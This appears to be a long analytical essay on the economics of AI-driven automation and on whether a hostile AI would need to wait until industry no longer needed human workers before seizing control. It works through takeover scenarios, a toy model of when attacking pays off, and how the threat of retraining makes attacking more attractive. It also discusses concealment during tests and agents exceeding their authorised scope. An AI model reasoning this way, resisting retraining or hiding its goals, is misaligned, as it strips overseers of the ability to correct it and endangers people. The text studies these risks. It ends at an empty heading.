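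Davidson and Hadshar thank Binder for helping to suggest the method based on factories, so his agreement with them is weaker evidence than an independent estimate would be. They are also less sure than their headline figure implies. At the end of their appendix, they estimate that the first doublings would take "on the order of a few years". The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years.

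They expect growth to speed up as manufacturers learn to make robots more cheaply, with the growth rate doubling after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. Suppose the number of robots takes a year to double at first, and this doubling time halves after every three doublings. The first three doublings take 3 years, the next three take 1.5 years, and the total stays under 6 years however many doublings follow. A real industry would run out of energy and space at some point, but the example shows how much the forecast depends on learning continuing at the same pace.

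### Would today's production methods still work?

Binder calls his main estimate conservative because companies designed the factories of 2017 around human workers. Automated factories wouldn't need offices or payroll departments. They could also use cheaper machines that wore out sooner, since a machine that lasts thirty years is a poor investment when the economy doubles every year. Some old methods might come back if robots made labour cheap. A steel mill from 1947, for example, employed many more people than a modern one but needed less equipment for each ton of steel. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that changes like these would bring the doubling time to four to eight months. Binder is sure that automated factories could do without offices, but much less sure how far companies could cut the cost of their machines.

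Some evidence suggests that the pattern of production is stable. *How production networks amplify economic growth* (2018) finds that industries' places in the supply network change much more slowly than their prices or productivity. For instance, a firm that makes metal parts tends to remain a supplier to carmakers. This supports using an old table to describe an economy a few years later, but nobody has observed what happens to the pattern when robots do all the work.

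A more serious weakness is that the tables use averages. The American table has a single line for semiconductors, which covers solar cells and simple diodes as well as AI processors. The calculation also treats the country as a closed economy, which assumes that American industry could make whatever it now imports. EUV machines are too small a share of spending to affect the growth rate much, but an economy that could neither import nor replace them would be as stuck as the lunar factory without its last 5% of parts. Binder's figure is therefore a good estimate of how fast heavy industry could grow if it had everything it needed, but it doesn't show whether an automated economy could make all of those things.

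The assumption that AI can do all human work is just as important. Binder argues that robots' bodies are already good enough, because people have long used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material and perform surgery, and amputees can farm and weld with a simple split hook. Holson found that people controlling today's humanoid robots still struggled with delicate work, which suggests that Binder is too optimistic about those robots. But an automated factory could use purpose-built arms with tools attached directly, so it might need much less dexterity than a factory designed for people.

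### Materials, land and permits

Binder's case that minerals won't run out is fairly strong. Mining makes up only about 1% of output, so even large increases in its costs would do little to slow overall growth. Copper is the most difficult common metal to supply. The copper content of the average ore has fallen from 2% in 1900 to about 0.5% today. Binder estimates that mining a ton of copper would take twice as much equipment if the economy grew fivefold. Manufacturers could switch to aluminium for many uses, and most overhead power lines already use it.

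Oil is much more limited. Building enough equipment to double the size of the world economy would take 700–1,000 billion barrels, and about 1,500 billion recoverable barrels remain. Growing the economy fivefold would take 2,500–3,500 billion. Coal could replace oil, but it would do terrible damage to the climate. Switching to solar power with batteries would raise the doubling time from 0.9 to about 1.5 years at 2030 prices, not counting construction delays, and nuclear power would raise it slightly less.

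The tables leave out land because it isn't manufactured, but it probably wouldn't limit the first few doublings. American power stations produce about 480 gigawatts on average. A solar farm produces roughly 10 watts per square metre, so matching their output would take about 48,000 square kilometres, or half a percent of the country. It is much harder to find land near a power line where the neighbours will accept a solar farm.

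Permits could delay a project for years or stop it, as with the blocked gas pipeline in New Mexico. Binder's calculation in the third part of his series assumes that AI removes all regulatory delays. In his article, he accepts that regulation would slow growth but thinks it couldn't stop it, because builders would move to the next state or country. This is plausible for a robot factory but less so for a chip industry that depends on a handful of suppliers. A forum user who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, commented that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but establishes "very little about its likelihood". That criticism is fair, since the tables cover what factories can produce but not whether governments would let people build them.

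### If people must still do one task in twenty

Binder thinks a few tasks AI can't do would limit growth less than one might expect. If people still had to do one task in twenty, he argues, production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers, because everyone who had lost a job could move to the remaining task. He expects someone would probably have automated that task by then.

If the task takes up 5% of all working hours, moving every worker onto it would let them do at most twenty times as much, because 100 workers would be doing it for every 5 who do it now. If the task took up 20% of working hours, the limit would be fivefold.

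The weak point is the assumption that workers can move between jobs. An accountant can't learn to service an EUV machine in a week, so a shortage of technicians could hold up chip production even if many accountants were unemployed. AI direction would make it easier for people to switch jobs, but they would still have to live near the work.

Economists have a broader objection, which is that output depends on whatever is scarcest. In Jones and Tonetti (2026), *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, the number σ measures how easily more work on one task can make up for less on another. At σ = 0 it can't do so at all, just as extra wheels don't make up for missing car bodies. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, economists at Stanford, set σ at 0.3. If machines became infinitely good at 95% of tasks, their formula says output would rise by a factor of only

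20^(σ/(1−σ)) = 20^0.43 ≈ 3.6.

The formula gives 3.6 rather than Binder's 20 because it keeps the amount of work on the remaining 5% of tasks fixed, while Binder assumes everyone moves to those tasks. An appendix to the same paper gives a formula for when labour is concentrated on fewer tasks. If people did every task at the start and then all moved to the last 5%, this formula would allow output to rise by a factor of up to 20^(1/(1−σ)), or about 72. With σ = 0, the limit is 20, the same as Binder's figure. The bottleneck objection therefore doesn't refute his claim, but it shows how much the claim depends on people being able to change jobs.

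Jones and Tonetti's stronger point is that if people must do some tasks forever, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at them, which they put at 0.5% a year. If machines eventually do everything, growth explodes in their model too. Their disagreement with Binder is therefore largely about whether and when machines take over the last tasks. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) argues that growth can't speed up much until machines have taken over the vast majority of these bottleneck tasks.

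Jones and Tonetti simulate two futures. If automation continues as it has in the American economy as a whole, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as computers have, growth reaches 9.6% by 2040 and explodes before 2060, unless some tasks always need people. These dates are shaky because Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT to estimate how quickly past tasks were automated. They report that halving its estimates would cut machines' yearly productivity advantage over people from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1.

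Critics think the model also leaves out what is new about AI. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, points out that companies would direct research at the bottlenecks, where the money would be, whereas the model spreads new ideas over all tasks. He also suggests adding digital workers, whose numbers could grow much faster than the human population. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *Weak links and limits to economic growth*, expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, mainly because automation would come sooner than Jones assumes. These are good reasons to doubt the slow forecasts, but neither critic has modeled how fast the bottlenecks would disappear.

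The two sides also measure different things. Jones and Tonetti forecast income for the whole economy, so kindergarten teachers count as a bottleneck. Binder counts physical production, which can double without them. Binder's measure is better for the AI supply chain. But Jones and Tonetti include rewiring a renovated building among their examples of work that may need people for decades, and AI would need electricians too.

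### How much time would people have?

Oversight would be easiest near the beginning, when growth was slowest. In Binder's model with current operating hours and no construction delays, electricity output takes 4.3 years to double, then 1.9, then 1.5. A government that needed three years to pass a law and train inspectors could finish during the first doubling. If it waited until the industry was doubling every year, the industry would grow eightfold before the inspectors started work. If the industry was doubling every six months, it would grow 64-fold.

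However, growth alone wouldn't make the industry independent of people. At one doubling a year, output could grow twentyfold in a little over four years. If one task in twenty still needed human workers, production would still stop if they left. People could keep all their initial leverage throughout those years, then lose it within months if automating the remaining tasks took only better software for robots the factories already had.

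## Would a hostile AI have to wait until it no longer needed people?

As long as production would stop without human workers, an AI that killed everyone would soon lose its electricity and be unable to replace its chips. A hostile AI, meaning a misaligned AI willing to harm people to reach its goals, would therefore have a good reason not to kill everyone until it no longer needed them. But it could take control while people kept working for it, and it could resist correction long before taking control.

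### Why killing everyone might be suicide

In 2022, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that losing a conflict with a very capable AI could look like everyone on Earth dropping dead in the same second. AI Impacts replies that humanity could lose in this way without the AI winning. The argument goes like this:

1. An AI with long-term goals has to keep running to achieve them.
2. To keep running, it needs electricity all the time and new chips every few years.
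3. People operate the power stations, make the chips and repair everything in between.
4. If the AI killed these people before it could do their work, it would eventually shut down.
5. It couldn't be confident of doing their work without practising, and people would probably notice the practice.

AI Impacts concludes that killing everyone before machines can do all the work would be a kind of murder-suicide, and a poor way to gain lasting power. That argument no longer applies once machines can do the work. In a discussion of *The AI Apocalypse Myth*, someone called human extinction "mass suicide" for AI. The reply was that this is probably true today, but will stop being true if AI learns to run the mines, factories and power stations.

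AI Impacts also posted the argument on the forum LessWrong, under the title *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* (TAI stands for transformative AI). One reader objected that an AI able to kill everyone at once would surely have made itself independent first. That may well be true, but the reader is then conceding the main point, that the AI would have to become independent before it attacked.

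A better objection is that the AI wouldn't need to run the whole supply chain straight away. Many chips and solar panels would keep working after the people who owned them were gone. If the AI had robots that could maintain this equipment and build more robots, it could run a few copies of itself and take decades to rebuild the rest of the supply chain. The robots would have to maintain themselves and their power supply from the first day. Today's humanoid robots still need people to repair them, so this isn't possible yet, but it could become possible well before machines can run a modern chip industry.

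### Practising in plain sight

To replace human workers, a hostile AI would need practical skill as well as robots with hands as good as a person's. AI Impacts points out that most people have good hands and still find it hard to learn a trade. An AI that had read every manual but never run a fab would be risking its future on untested skills. It would also have to practise for a long time, because a mistake in maintaining a turbine might not cause a breakdown for years.

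AI Impacts thinks people would find it much easier to notice an AI making chips or running its own power grid than to find out whether it was lying about its goals. This is convincing if the AI has to build a chip industry in secret, but much less so if companies automate their own factories, because then everyone can see it happening and nobody has a reason to object. In the AI 2027 scenario, the AI has little trouble getting people to deploy it widely, because "it's what the humans wanted to do anyways".

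During the murky period that Cotra expects, even the AI might not know how far ordinary automation had made the remaining workers replaceable. If people still step in at a factory twice a month, it is hard to tell what would happen if they never came back. Companies have no commercial reason to test this by sending everyone home for a year, and an AI that proposed it would attract attention.

A cautious AI would therefore wait longer than it needed to, but a careless one might not wait at all. Another LessWrong reader describes an outcome closer to a nuclear meltdown than a nuclear war, in which a fairly weak AI plays the part of a villain, seizes computers and power, and does terrible damage. When it later needs a repair, it gets no answer from the people who used to do it.

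### AIs that don't plan ahead

An AI without long-term goals might not care that it was dooming itself. AI Impacts answers that such an AI would also have less reason to gather power, and so less reason to kill everyone. This is a good reply to the worry about deliberate takeovers. But such an AI would also have no reason to protect the power stations and fabs it depends on, so its dependence wouldn't stop it from acting recklessly.

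How far ahead the AI plans matters because supplies run out at different speeds. An AI trying to finish a task by tonight gains nothing from protecting a fab whose next chips will be ready in three months. It might protect the power station, because it needs electricity to finish. An AI with plans for the next century has to protect both, along with the mines and the machine builders.

### Why extinction is especially difficult

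RAND, an American research organisation, studied in 2025 whether AI could cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer, who led the project, describes it in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They examined whether an AI could cause extinction through nuclear war, pandemics or climate change, but not whether it would try.

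The team concluded that human extinction would be very hard to cause but not impossible. Nuclear war would most likely leave survivors. The team couldn't rule out extinction through pandemics or extreme warming, though causing it either way would be immensely difficult. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could be enough for the species to recover.

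According to Vermeer, an AI would have to meet four conditions to cause human extinction. It would have to adopt extinction as an objective, gain control of the physical systems that create the threat, and hide its actions while persuading people to help it. It would also have to keep operating without human support, because it would still have work to do after society began to collapse.

An AI's need to keep running without people is a stronger reason to wait in Vermeer's account than in the AI Impacts argument. In the AI Impacts argument, the AI kills everyone and then runs down. In Vermeer's account, it might fail before killing everyone, because the collapse it caused could cut off its electricity while hundreds of thousands of people were still alive. Those people would suffer terribly, but they could outlast the AI.

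The Existential Risk Observatory replied in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025) that RAND had set the wrong threshold, because an AI could take control without killing everyone. Conquerors seldom kill everyone. The bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed about 1,150 of the Netherlands' 9 million people, or one in 8,000, and that was enough to make the country surrender. Once in control, an AI that wanted to cause extinction could take as long as it liked.

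The Rotterdam figure leaves out the soldiers who died in the invasion and the large army that stood ready to occupy the country. An AI without robots would need people to occupy a country. But the general point is right, and it limits what we can conclude from RAND's analysis about outcomes other than extinction. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) treats extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent loss of human influence as separate endpoints, each of which needs its own argument. Evidence that extinction is difficult is therefore not evidence that people would stay in charge.

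### Taking control while people keep working

Cotra accepts that AIs would need to be self-sufficient before they killed the last person. But she thinks they could plausibly take over the world, and keep firm control of it, while people still did key physical work. They could then become self-sufficient partly by manipulating or forcing people to build what they needed. She therefore warns against putting off safety measures until AI is obviously self-sufficient. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* makes a similar distinction, arguing that an AI could rule over people without any robots but would need its own robots to rule a world without people.

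A hostile AI that still needed people would keep them alive, but it wouldn't necessarily treat them well. One reply to the "mass suicide" argument was that people depend on animals and so keep enormous numbers of livestock. A LessWrong reader expected that an AI's cheapest and quickest route to self-sufficiency would involve keeping some people around, possibly for generations.

AI Impacts doubts that an AI could get all the workers it needs to cooperate. They live all over the world and disagree about politics, so persuading them would be much harder than persuading a small group the AI had chosen. This would be a serious obstacle if every worker had to agree to serve an AI, but most would only have to keep going to work. A copper miner doesn't ask who will use the copper, and would probably keep working if the mine's owner started following an AI's advice. The AI would mainly have to win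 over or deceive the people who give orders.

Holden Karnofsky argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes, that AIs could overthrow humanity without being smarter than people. He assumes for the sake of argument that AIs with roughly human abilities work together to do this. Training an AI takes far more computing power than running it, so he estimates that the computers used to train the first human-level AI could then run several hundred million copies for about a year, equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers and do research that lets each computer run more copies.

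Karnofsky agrees that people could make things harder for the AIs by switching off the servers, but he expects the AIs to find human allies who would rent property and computers for them. A fairly small amount of property that was safe from shutdown could house a huge number of AIs.

These numbers are a good reason to take the AIs' chance of winning seriously, but a weaker reason to think they could manage without people afterwards. Several hundred million copies could do a huge amount of planning, but none of them could replace a turbine blade without a robot or a person. Extra copies also wouldn't protect them from a power cut if they all used the same grid. The allies Karnofsky describes would therefore have to do much more than sign leases, and somebody would have to keep those allies' own suppliers working too.

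An AI that ruled through human workers would also be vulnerable to them, and if millions of people could stop it by refusing to work, it wouldn't yet have the irreversible control that the term "AI takeover" implies. But people can lose control in practice even if they could regain it by acting together. They might not know that an AI was in charge, and the first power station crew to walk out would cut off power to its own neighbours while other stations kept the AI running.

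### Resisting correction

An AI could resist correction without putting its supply chain at risk. It might hide what it can do during a test, or give misleading answers about its goals, so that its developers see no reason to retrain it. Neither would shut down power stations or hurt anyone, and the main danger to the AI is that its developers find out.

Human leverage may even encourage this kind of resistance. If people can cut the power, open defiance is dangerous for the AI, and it gains more by hiding its goals. The AI's dependence on people therefore protects them better against extinction than against takeover, and it hardly protects them against concealment.

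### The AI 2027 scenario

All three outcomes occur in AI 2027, the 2025 scenario in which people want to deploy the AI anyway. Kokotajlo and Lifland are two of its authors. They describe a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems help to build their own successors. In the version where the company keeps racing against China, events unfold like this:

| Date | What the AI does | Does it still need people? |
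| --- | --- | --- |
| Autumn 2027 | Secretly designs its successor to serve its own goals | Yes, completely |
| December 2027 | Gains officials' trust and avoids an open coup | Yes |
| 2028 | Directs workers who build robot factories | Yes, for much of the physical work |
| 2029 | Runs an economy in which most people have no real work | Hardly |
| Mid-2030 | Kills everyone | No |

In December 2027 the AI could plausibly launch a coup, but it holds back because people could probably still "pull the plug". The two authors explain in their notes that it cares more about reliability than speed. It would lose very little by starting to colonise space a few years later, but it might lose everything if an attack failed. People still have nuclear weapons and most of the world's physical strength.

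Yet according to the scenario, this was probably the last month in which people had any plausible chance of keeping control. The AI's dependence on people delays human extinction by about two and a half years but doesn't prevent the takeover. The AI uses that time to make itself independent, with help from well-paid people.

The scenario's robot factories grow implausibly fast. By the end of 2028 they make a million robots a month, or 12 million a year. That's 240 times the 50,000 humanoids that Counterpoint projects for 2026. Doubling production every year would give only 200,000 in 2028. Kokotajlo and Lifland imagine industry converting about five times as fast as it did in the Second World War, and say the robots would depend on human mines and shipments at first. They also say their median date for human-level AI is later than the scenario's.

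But a shortage of robots would only delay the killing in this story and lengthen the period in which people worked for an AI they no longer controlled. The takeover depends much more on officials trusting the AI and ignoring warnings from their own safety staff. The authors deliberately keep the AI's methods ordinary, and they think the story would still make sense if the AI were only as persuasive as a typical corporate lobbyist. Better oversight at the company could therefore change the outcome more than a shortage of robots could.

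### When does waiting pay?

A simple model shows how the AI's dependence affects its decision. Let p be the chance that it prevails against people, and s the chance that enough of its supply chain survives for it to keep going. V is the value to the AI of winning and surviving, and W is the value to it of continuing under human control. Assume that it gets nothing if it loses or shuts down. It then does better by acting if

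p · s · V > W.

Suppose that p is 0.5 and W is 0.1V. If people do nearly all the physical work, s might be 0.05. Acting is then worth 0.5 × 0.05 × V = 0.025V, which is less than 0.1V, so the AI waits. If machines do nearly all the work, s might be 0.9. Acting is then worth 0.45V, which is more than 0.1V, so the AI acts.

It switches at s = 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2. In this example the AI attacks as soon as it has a one in five chance of managing without people, rather than waiting until it no longer needs them, because it values winning so much more than the status quo. An AI that put more weight on avoiding failure would wait longer.

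The result also depends on the kind of attack. If the AI takes control and keeps people working, its supply chain might have a 0.9 chance of surviving even today. Suppose this is harder than a surprise attack, so p is only 0.2. Acting is then worth 0.2 × 0.9 × V = 0.18V, and the AI goes ahead although it can't replace a single worker. If p were 0.1, acting would be worth 0.09V and the AI would wait, mainly because people would probably defeat it. Its need for workers barely reduces the value of acting. V would probably be somewhat lower too, since the AI would have to feed its workers and risk strikes.

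All these numbers are invented, and p and s would be harder to separate in a real attack, since a long fight could damage the power grid even if the AI eventually won. An AI might also have no settled goals to put a value on. The model is useful mainly for separating two restraints that people often lump together: making an AI likely to lose and making it unable to survive a victory.

The model also shows that people can restrain an AI by making cooperation worthwhile. The Live Science opinion article *We're the best servants anyone could dream of* argues that people already spend their days building server farms and power plants for AI, so a superintelligent AI would have little reason to get rid of them. In the model, this means W is high. That's plausible for an AI that mainly wants more computers, but if the AI wants something people would forbid, W is low however hard they work.

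### Fear of retraining

An AI's developers can retrain it to have different goals or replace it with another model. If the AI cares about its present goals and expects this to happen, carrying on under human control is worth less to it. Let r be the chance that its developers change its goals or replace it, and assume it gets nothing in that case. Then W is no longer 0.1V but

W = (1 − r) × 0.1V.

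If r is 0.8, W falls to 0.02V. Attacking with an s of 0.05 is still worth only 0.025V, but that's now more than waiting is worth. The AI therefore attacks, even though it depends on people as much as before and still has only a 2.5% chance of winning and surviving. With these numbers, it switches from waiting to attacking when r rises above 0.75.

The AI could also wait and attack later, when machines do more of the work. Suppose it gets almost nothing while under human control, and s will rise from 0.05 to 0.9 in five years. If its chance of retraining or replacement is 30% a year, it has a 0.7⁵ ≈ 17% chance of lasting that long with its goals intact. Planning to attack later is then worth 0.17 × 0.45V ≈ 0.076V, about three times as much as attacking now. If the chance of retraining or replacement is 50% a year, its chance of lasting falls to about 3%, and attacking now is better.

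Slower automation keeps people necessary for longer, but it also gives a hostile AI less to gain by waiting if it will soon be replaced. Companies often replace their leading models within a year, so a hostile model might have no realistic chance of still being in use when industry can run without people. If it attacked early instead, it would probably fail, and the attempt would at least give people a clear warning.

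Replacement matters much less to the AI if its successor shares its goals. The AI in AI 2027 can be patient because it designs the next model to make the world safe for itself. Kokotajlo and Lifland don't think the AI would try to escape from its data centre, because someone would eventually notice. But they list reasons they could be wrong. The AI might struggle to pass on its goals. It might also expect only mild consequences if caught, because a company in a race could rush the retraining and do it badly.

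Retraining a misaligned AI still makes sense, because leaving it alone would give it more time to prepare. But the AI's dependence on people is a less reliable safeguard while developers are trying to correct it, so they would need other safeguards during that time, such as limits on what it can access.

### What unauthorised behaviour can show

In 2026, some AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, went beyond their authorised scope, which shows that telling an agent to stay within limits doesn't reliably work. This matters for the scenarios above because an AI that always respected its permissions couldn't gather resources without its developers' knowledge.

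It's much weaker evidence that an AI would weigh p, s, V and W. An agent might use a system without permission simply because that helps it finish its task. It may have no goal that lasts beyond the task, and no preference about whether its developers retrain it afterwards. If so, neither the model nor the comforting prediction that the AI will wait applies to it. An agent that ignores its limits without considering its own survival is closer to the meltdown story than to the patient AI in AI 2027.

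To test the model, researchers would have to change one part of the situation at a time. They could tell some copies of an AI that they would soon be replaced, and tell others that they would stay in use. They could also vary whether breaking a rule would damage something the AI needed. If the threat of replacement led to more rule-breaking, and the risk to the AI's own supplies led to less, that would support the model. However, the AI might recognise the test. The researchers in AI 2027 set traps of this kind, but their AI is clever enough to suspect a trap.

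Good behaviour also wouldn't show that an AI has no hostile goals. Karnofsky compares hostile AIs to people planning a revolution, who mostly don't attack until they have a real chance of winning. Until then, an AI like that would behave as well as one with no hostile goals.

Cotra suggests looking for steps towards self-sufficiency instead, because an AI that wanted to take over soon would need to make them. But companies have their own reasons to automate, so the most informative cases would be those where automation makes little commercial sense. An AI that kept recommending robots for a small valve factory, where people did the job more cheaply, would deserve more suspicion than one that recommended them for an overworked fab.

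## Who would control the inputs if no AI were hostile?

Suppose no AI system is hostile, and machines can run the mines, power stations and chip plants. Ordinary workers would still lose their leverage, because production would continue if they stopped working. That leverage would pass to the owners of these facilities, to the governments that can give those owners orders, or to AI systems that make decisions for either.

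The most important question is who has the final say when a company and a government disagree. A government might order a company to switch off a data centre that has its own gas plant. If the company refuses and the plant's control system accepts commands only from the company, the government has to block the gas pipeline or send in the police. It will probably succeed as long as it has police, or machines, that obey it.

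Owners therefore depend on the state, which protects their property and can take it away. They also depend on each other, because no company owns the whole AI supply chain. No government can command all of it either, since its chokepoints are in several countries. Even if ASML had no human workers, it could still refuse to sell its machines. Automation would concentrate control much more if a single company or country could make everything it needed (full closure).

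An AI system has no legal right to the plant it manages, so in principle the owner can dismiss it. In practice, the owner must also notice a problem and have another way to run the plant. Sienicki and Sienicki note that delegation alone isn't permanent disempowerment, because people may keep the right to decide, the ability to replace the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. An owner with none of these still legally owns the plant but has very little control over it.

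### The argument for gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) starts from the claim that economies, cultures and governments now serve people fairly well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions can't work without people. A company has to offer wages that attract workers, and a government needs people who are healthy and educated enough to pay taxes. This dependence gives people influence even when nobody asks for their opinion, and it is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

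AI could take over the work and much of the thinking. Institutions would then have less reason to look after people. People's deliberate choices would also count for less, since someone without wages has little to spend. Institutions already reward some behaviour that is bad for people. A company may profit from an addictive product, for example, but its employees can object, leak documents or quit. An AI system might pursue the same profit more effectively and without objecting.

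Losing influence in one area then causes people to lose it in others. Companies that grow rich from automation can pay for lobbying, win weaker rules and automate faster. If AI systems produce most of the news and entertainment, they may also change what people think about AI, and so which laws people vote for. People can normally use one institution to repair another, as when voters elect a government that breaks up a monopoly. Kulveit and colleagues worry that people would lose influence over all these institutions at about the same time. In the worst case, people could no longer get enough resources to feed themselves, even though no AI had attacked them.

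Reinforcement doesn't have to mean collapse, however. Suppose that people lose 10% of their economic influence, that a fraction a of this loss carries over into politics, and that a fraction b of the political loss carries back into the economy. If this continues, the total economic loss is

10% × (1 + ab + (ab)² + …) = 10% / (1 − ab).

If a and b are both 0.5, the loss ends up at about 13%, only slightly worse than the original 10%. If both are 0.9, it reaches about 53%. If ab is 1 or more, the losses continue until no influence is left. Nobody has measured a or b, and influence may not be measurable this neatly. But the argument depends on the links being strong, and a list of examples isn't enough to show that they are.

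Critics also question the first step, arguing that if institutions already serve people badly, people have less to lose from automation than the argument assumes. This objection isn't very reassuring, because people would also have weaker institutions for correcting the problem.

### Governments that don't need taxpayers

Governments have long needed their citizens as taxpayers and soldiers. Binder argues that this need has kept governments accountable, and that citizens who provided neither taxes nor military service would lose their leverage over the state. He compares them to horses, which worked fields and carried cavalry until engines replaced them. Rulers funded by oil can already ignore their people, and he thinks full automation could put every government in that position.

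A similar argument is called the intelligence curse, after the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to have poorer citizens and worse governments than one would expect. States and companies invest in people largely because it pays. A school produces future taxpayers, and a good salary keeps an engineer from leaving. If AI did the work, these investments would earn nothing. AI might also weaken people's position more than oil does, because an oil state still needs people to run its ministries and army, and its oil eventually runs out.

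In an invented example of how this would affect taxes, automation doubles an economy's output and removes most wages, while tax rates stay at 30% on wages and 20% on owners' income.

| | Before automation | After automation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Output | 100 | 200 |
| Wages | 60 | 10 |
| Owners' income | 40 | 190 |
| Tax from wages | 18 | 3 |
| Tax from owners | 8 | 38 |
| Share of tax that comes from wages | 69% | 7% |

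Before automation, a refusal by all workers to pay tax would bankrupt this government. After automation, the same refusal would cost it 7% of its revenue, and the remainder would still be well above what it collected before. The owners now have strong leverage over the government instead, because they could threaten to move their factories abroad.

On the same figures, the government could look after everyone cheaply. Workers' income after tax has fallen from 42 to 7. To make up the missing 35 and still spend 26 on everything else, the government would have to raise the tax on owners from 20% to about 31%. The owners would keep 132, compared with 32 before automation. So the workers in this economy would be poor only if nobody could make the government raise the tax. Binder likewise says that none of this is inevitable, and estimates that within a decade or so of full automation, industry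 could give every person the living standard of a wealthy American.

One objection is that many people already get support without working. Children and people of retirement age make up about four in ten Americans, and some people with severe disabilities who will never hold a job receive care all their lives. This is good evidence that institutions also help people who aren't useful to them. But most of these people have relatives who work, many have worked or will, and they all live under governments that need the other adults. Their support shows that votes, family ties and compassion count for a lot, but not whether these would be enough if the government needed hardly anyone.

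Workers might also become more important before they became unnecessary. In the early boom that Binder describes, investors compete for machinery and construction crews, the prices of physical goods rise, and more people may go to work in factories. Workers would have a strong bargaining position for a few years. If they used it only to get higher wages, they would have little left when the boom ended, so they would do better to ask for something that lasts, such as shares in the factories or legal rights to part of the income.

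Competition between countries would make it harder for governments to be generous. An automated state wouldn't need many people to build or use its weapons, so a small country with automated industry could outgun a much larger one without it. If output doubles every year, a country that starts two years earlier produces four times as much. Governments would therefore be under pressure to spend their surplus on more factories rather than pensions, at least until they felt safe.

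### Coups without many accomplices

A leader who wants to seize power illegally needs soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the government running, but some of them may refuse, and so may other workers. In 1920, a general strike that cut off Berlin's electricity, gas and water helped defeat a coup within days. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that AI could remove the need for this cooperation. The report, published by Forethought, considers AI systems that are better than the best human experts at tasks like developing weapons, planning strategy and breaking into computers.

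Forethought describes three ways such systems could make a coup easier. A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to that leader. Someone could train an AI that seems to serve the government but is secretly loyal to the person who trained it. Or a few people could get exclusive access to the most capable systems and use them to build up power until they were ready to act. The most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the companies that build the most advanced AI, and Forethought warns that even established democracies aren't safe.

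An AI system that helped with such a coup could be perfectly obedient to its controller, so making AI follow instructions more reliably wouldn't prevent the coup and could even help it. The risk depends on whose instructions the system follows and whether it refuses illegal ones. An automated police force that actually refused illegal orders could be safer than a human one, because nobody could bribe or frighten it. But somebody would have to write its instructions, and other people would need some way to check them.

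Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI companies enforce rules against misuse, check their systems for secret loyalties and share their most advanced models with several groups. They want governments to oversee these companies more closely and to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. These measures rely on competition among owners, which is a reasonable safeguard against any one of them because a company that threatens to stop supplying the army has much less power if two others can replace it.

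Competition would do less for people who own nothing. Three rival companies could keep each other in check and all ignore the public, just as rival landowners could compete and still agree that peasants shouldn't vote. Competition can also force owners to delegate more to AI than they would like.

### Companies that supply one another

In March 2021, the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch published a story about what that pressure could lead to. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, companies buy software to advise their managers and find that it can do nearly all of the managers' work. Companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated ones, in materials, property, construction and utilities, begin to trade mostly with each other and with manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything. This network, which Critch calls the production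 web, needs nothing from companies outside it. Within a few years, most of its members have replaced all their workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.

At first, people benefit from this. Goods are so cheap that nobody can prove in court that the companies are harming consumers. The companies trade too quickly for regulators to follow, and even their boards can't tell whether the companies are serving people or merely keeping them content. By the time everyone agrees there is a problem, people depend on the companies too much to stop them. Eventually industry uses up or destroys farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and machines don't.

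Critch tells the story several times with different details. In one version, automated banks keep up with the trading and regulators demand detailed reports. But some countries loosen their rules to attract the companies, and the stricter countries have to follow or fall behind. Governments can't shut the companies down without a civil war against the companies and everyone who relies on them. Critch argues that it hardly matters who automates first. He compares the process to a group of people walking to a restaurant. If one of them gets distracted, the others keep going and that person catches up. Similarly, closing or reforming a single company wouldn't stop the move to automation, because its competitors would carry on.

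The story leaves out chipmaking, the hardest part of the supply chain. Construction firms and utilities could trade with each other without human help, but their robots and software would need chips, and a 3D printer can't make the EUV machines used to produce advanced ones. Until the production web included companies like ASML and TSMC and their suppliers, outsiders would still have a way to stop it.

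Critics have also asked why a company would keep producing until its human owners had no water, if its AI does what the board wants and the board wants to benefit those owners. Critch answers that competition changes what the board asks for. At first, the AI checks its decisions with the board. This slows the company down, so the board tells the AI to stop checking, even though the AI warns that it will then follow the board's wishes less closely. All the boards would prefer everyone to slow down, but a company that did so alone would fall behind its competitors. He concludes that the companies need a way to make and enforce an agreement, and that this deserves more research than making each AI slightly more obedient.

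How serious this is depends on how much a company would lose by looking after people. Suppose automated companies double in size every year if they reinvest their whole surplus. A company that gives 1% of its surplus to people doubles 9.9 times in ten years rather than 10, so it ends up only about 7% smaller than a rival that gives nothing. By then it has grown more than 900-fold, so 1% of its surplus is worth over nine times its original surplus. A company that gives away half its surplus doubles only five times and ends up 32 times smaller than the rival that gives nothing.

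This favours the critics in the long run, since a tiny share of a huge economy would keep everyone comfortable. Critch accepts that the long-run cost is tiny, but he expects companies that ignore people to win early on. This is plausible because 1% of the surplus wouldn't support many people at the start, and a company that gave enough to support them would quickly fall behind. An agreement among companies or governments would therefore be most valuable during the first few doublings. Taxes could have the same effect if every company had to pay them, but a country that taxed alone might lose its companies to its neighbours.

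### The cost of switching AI off

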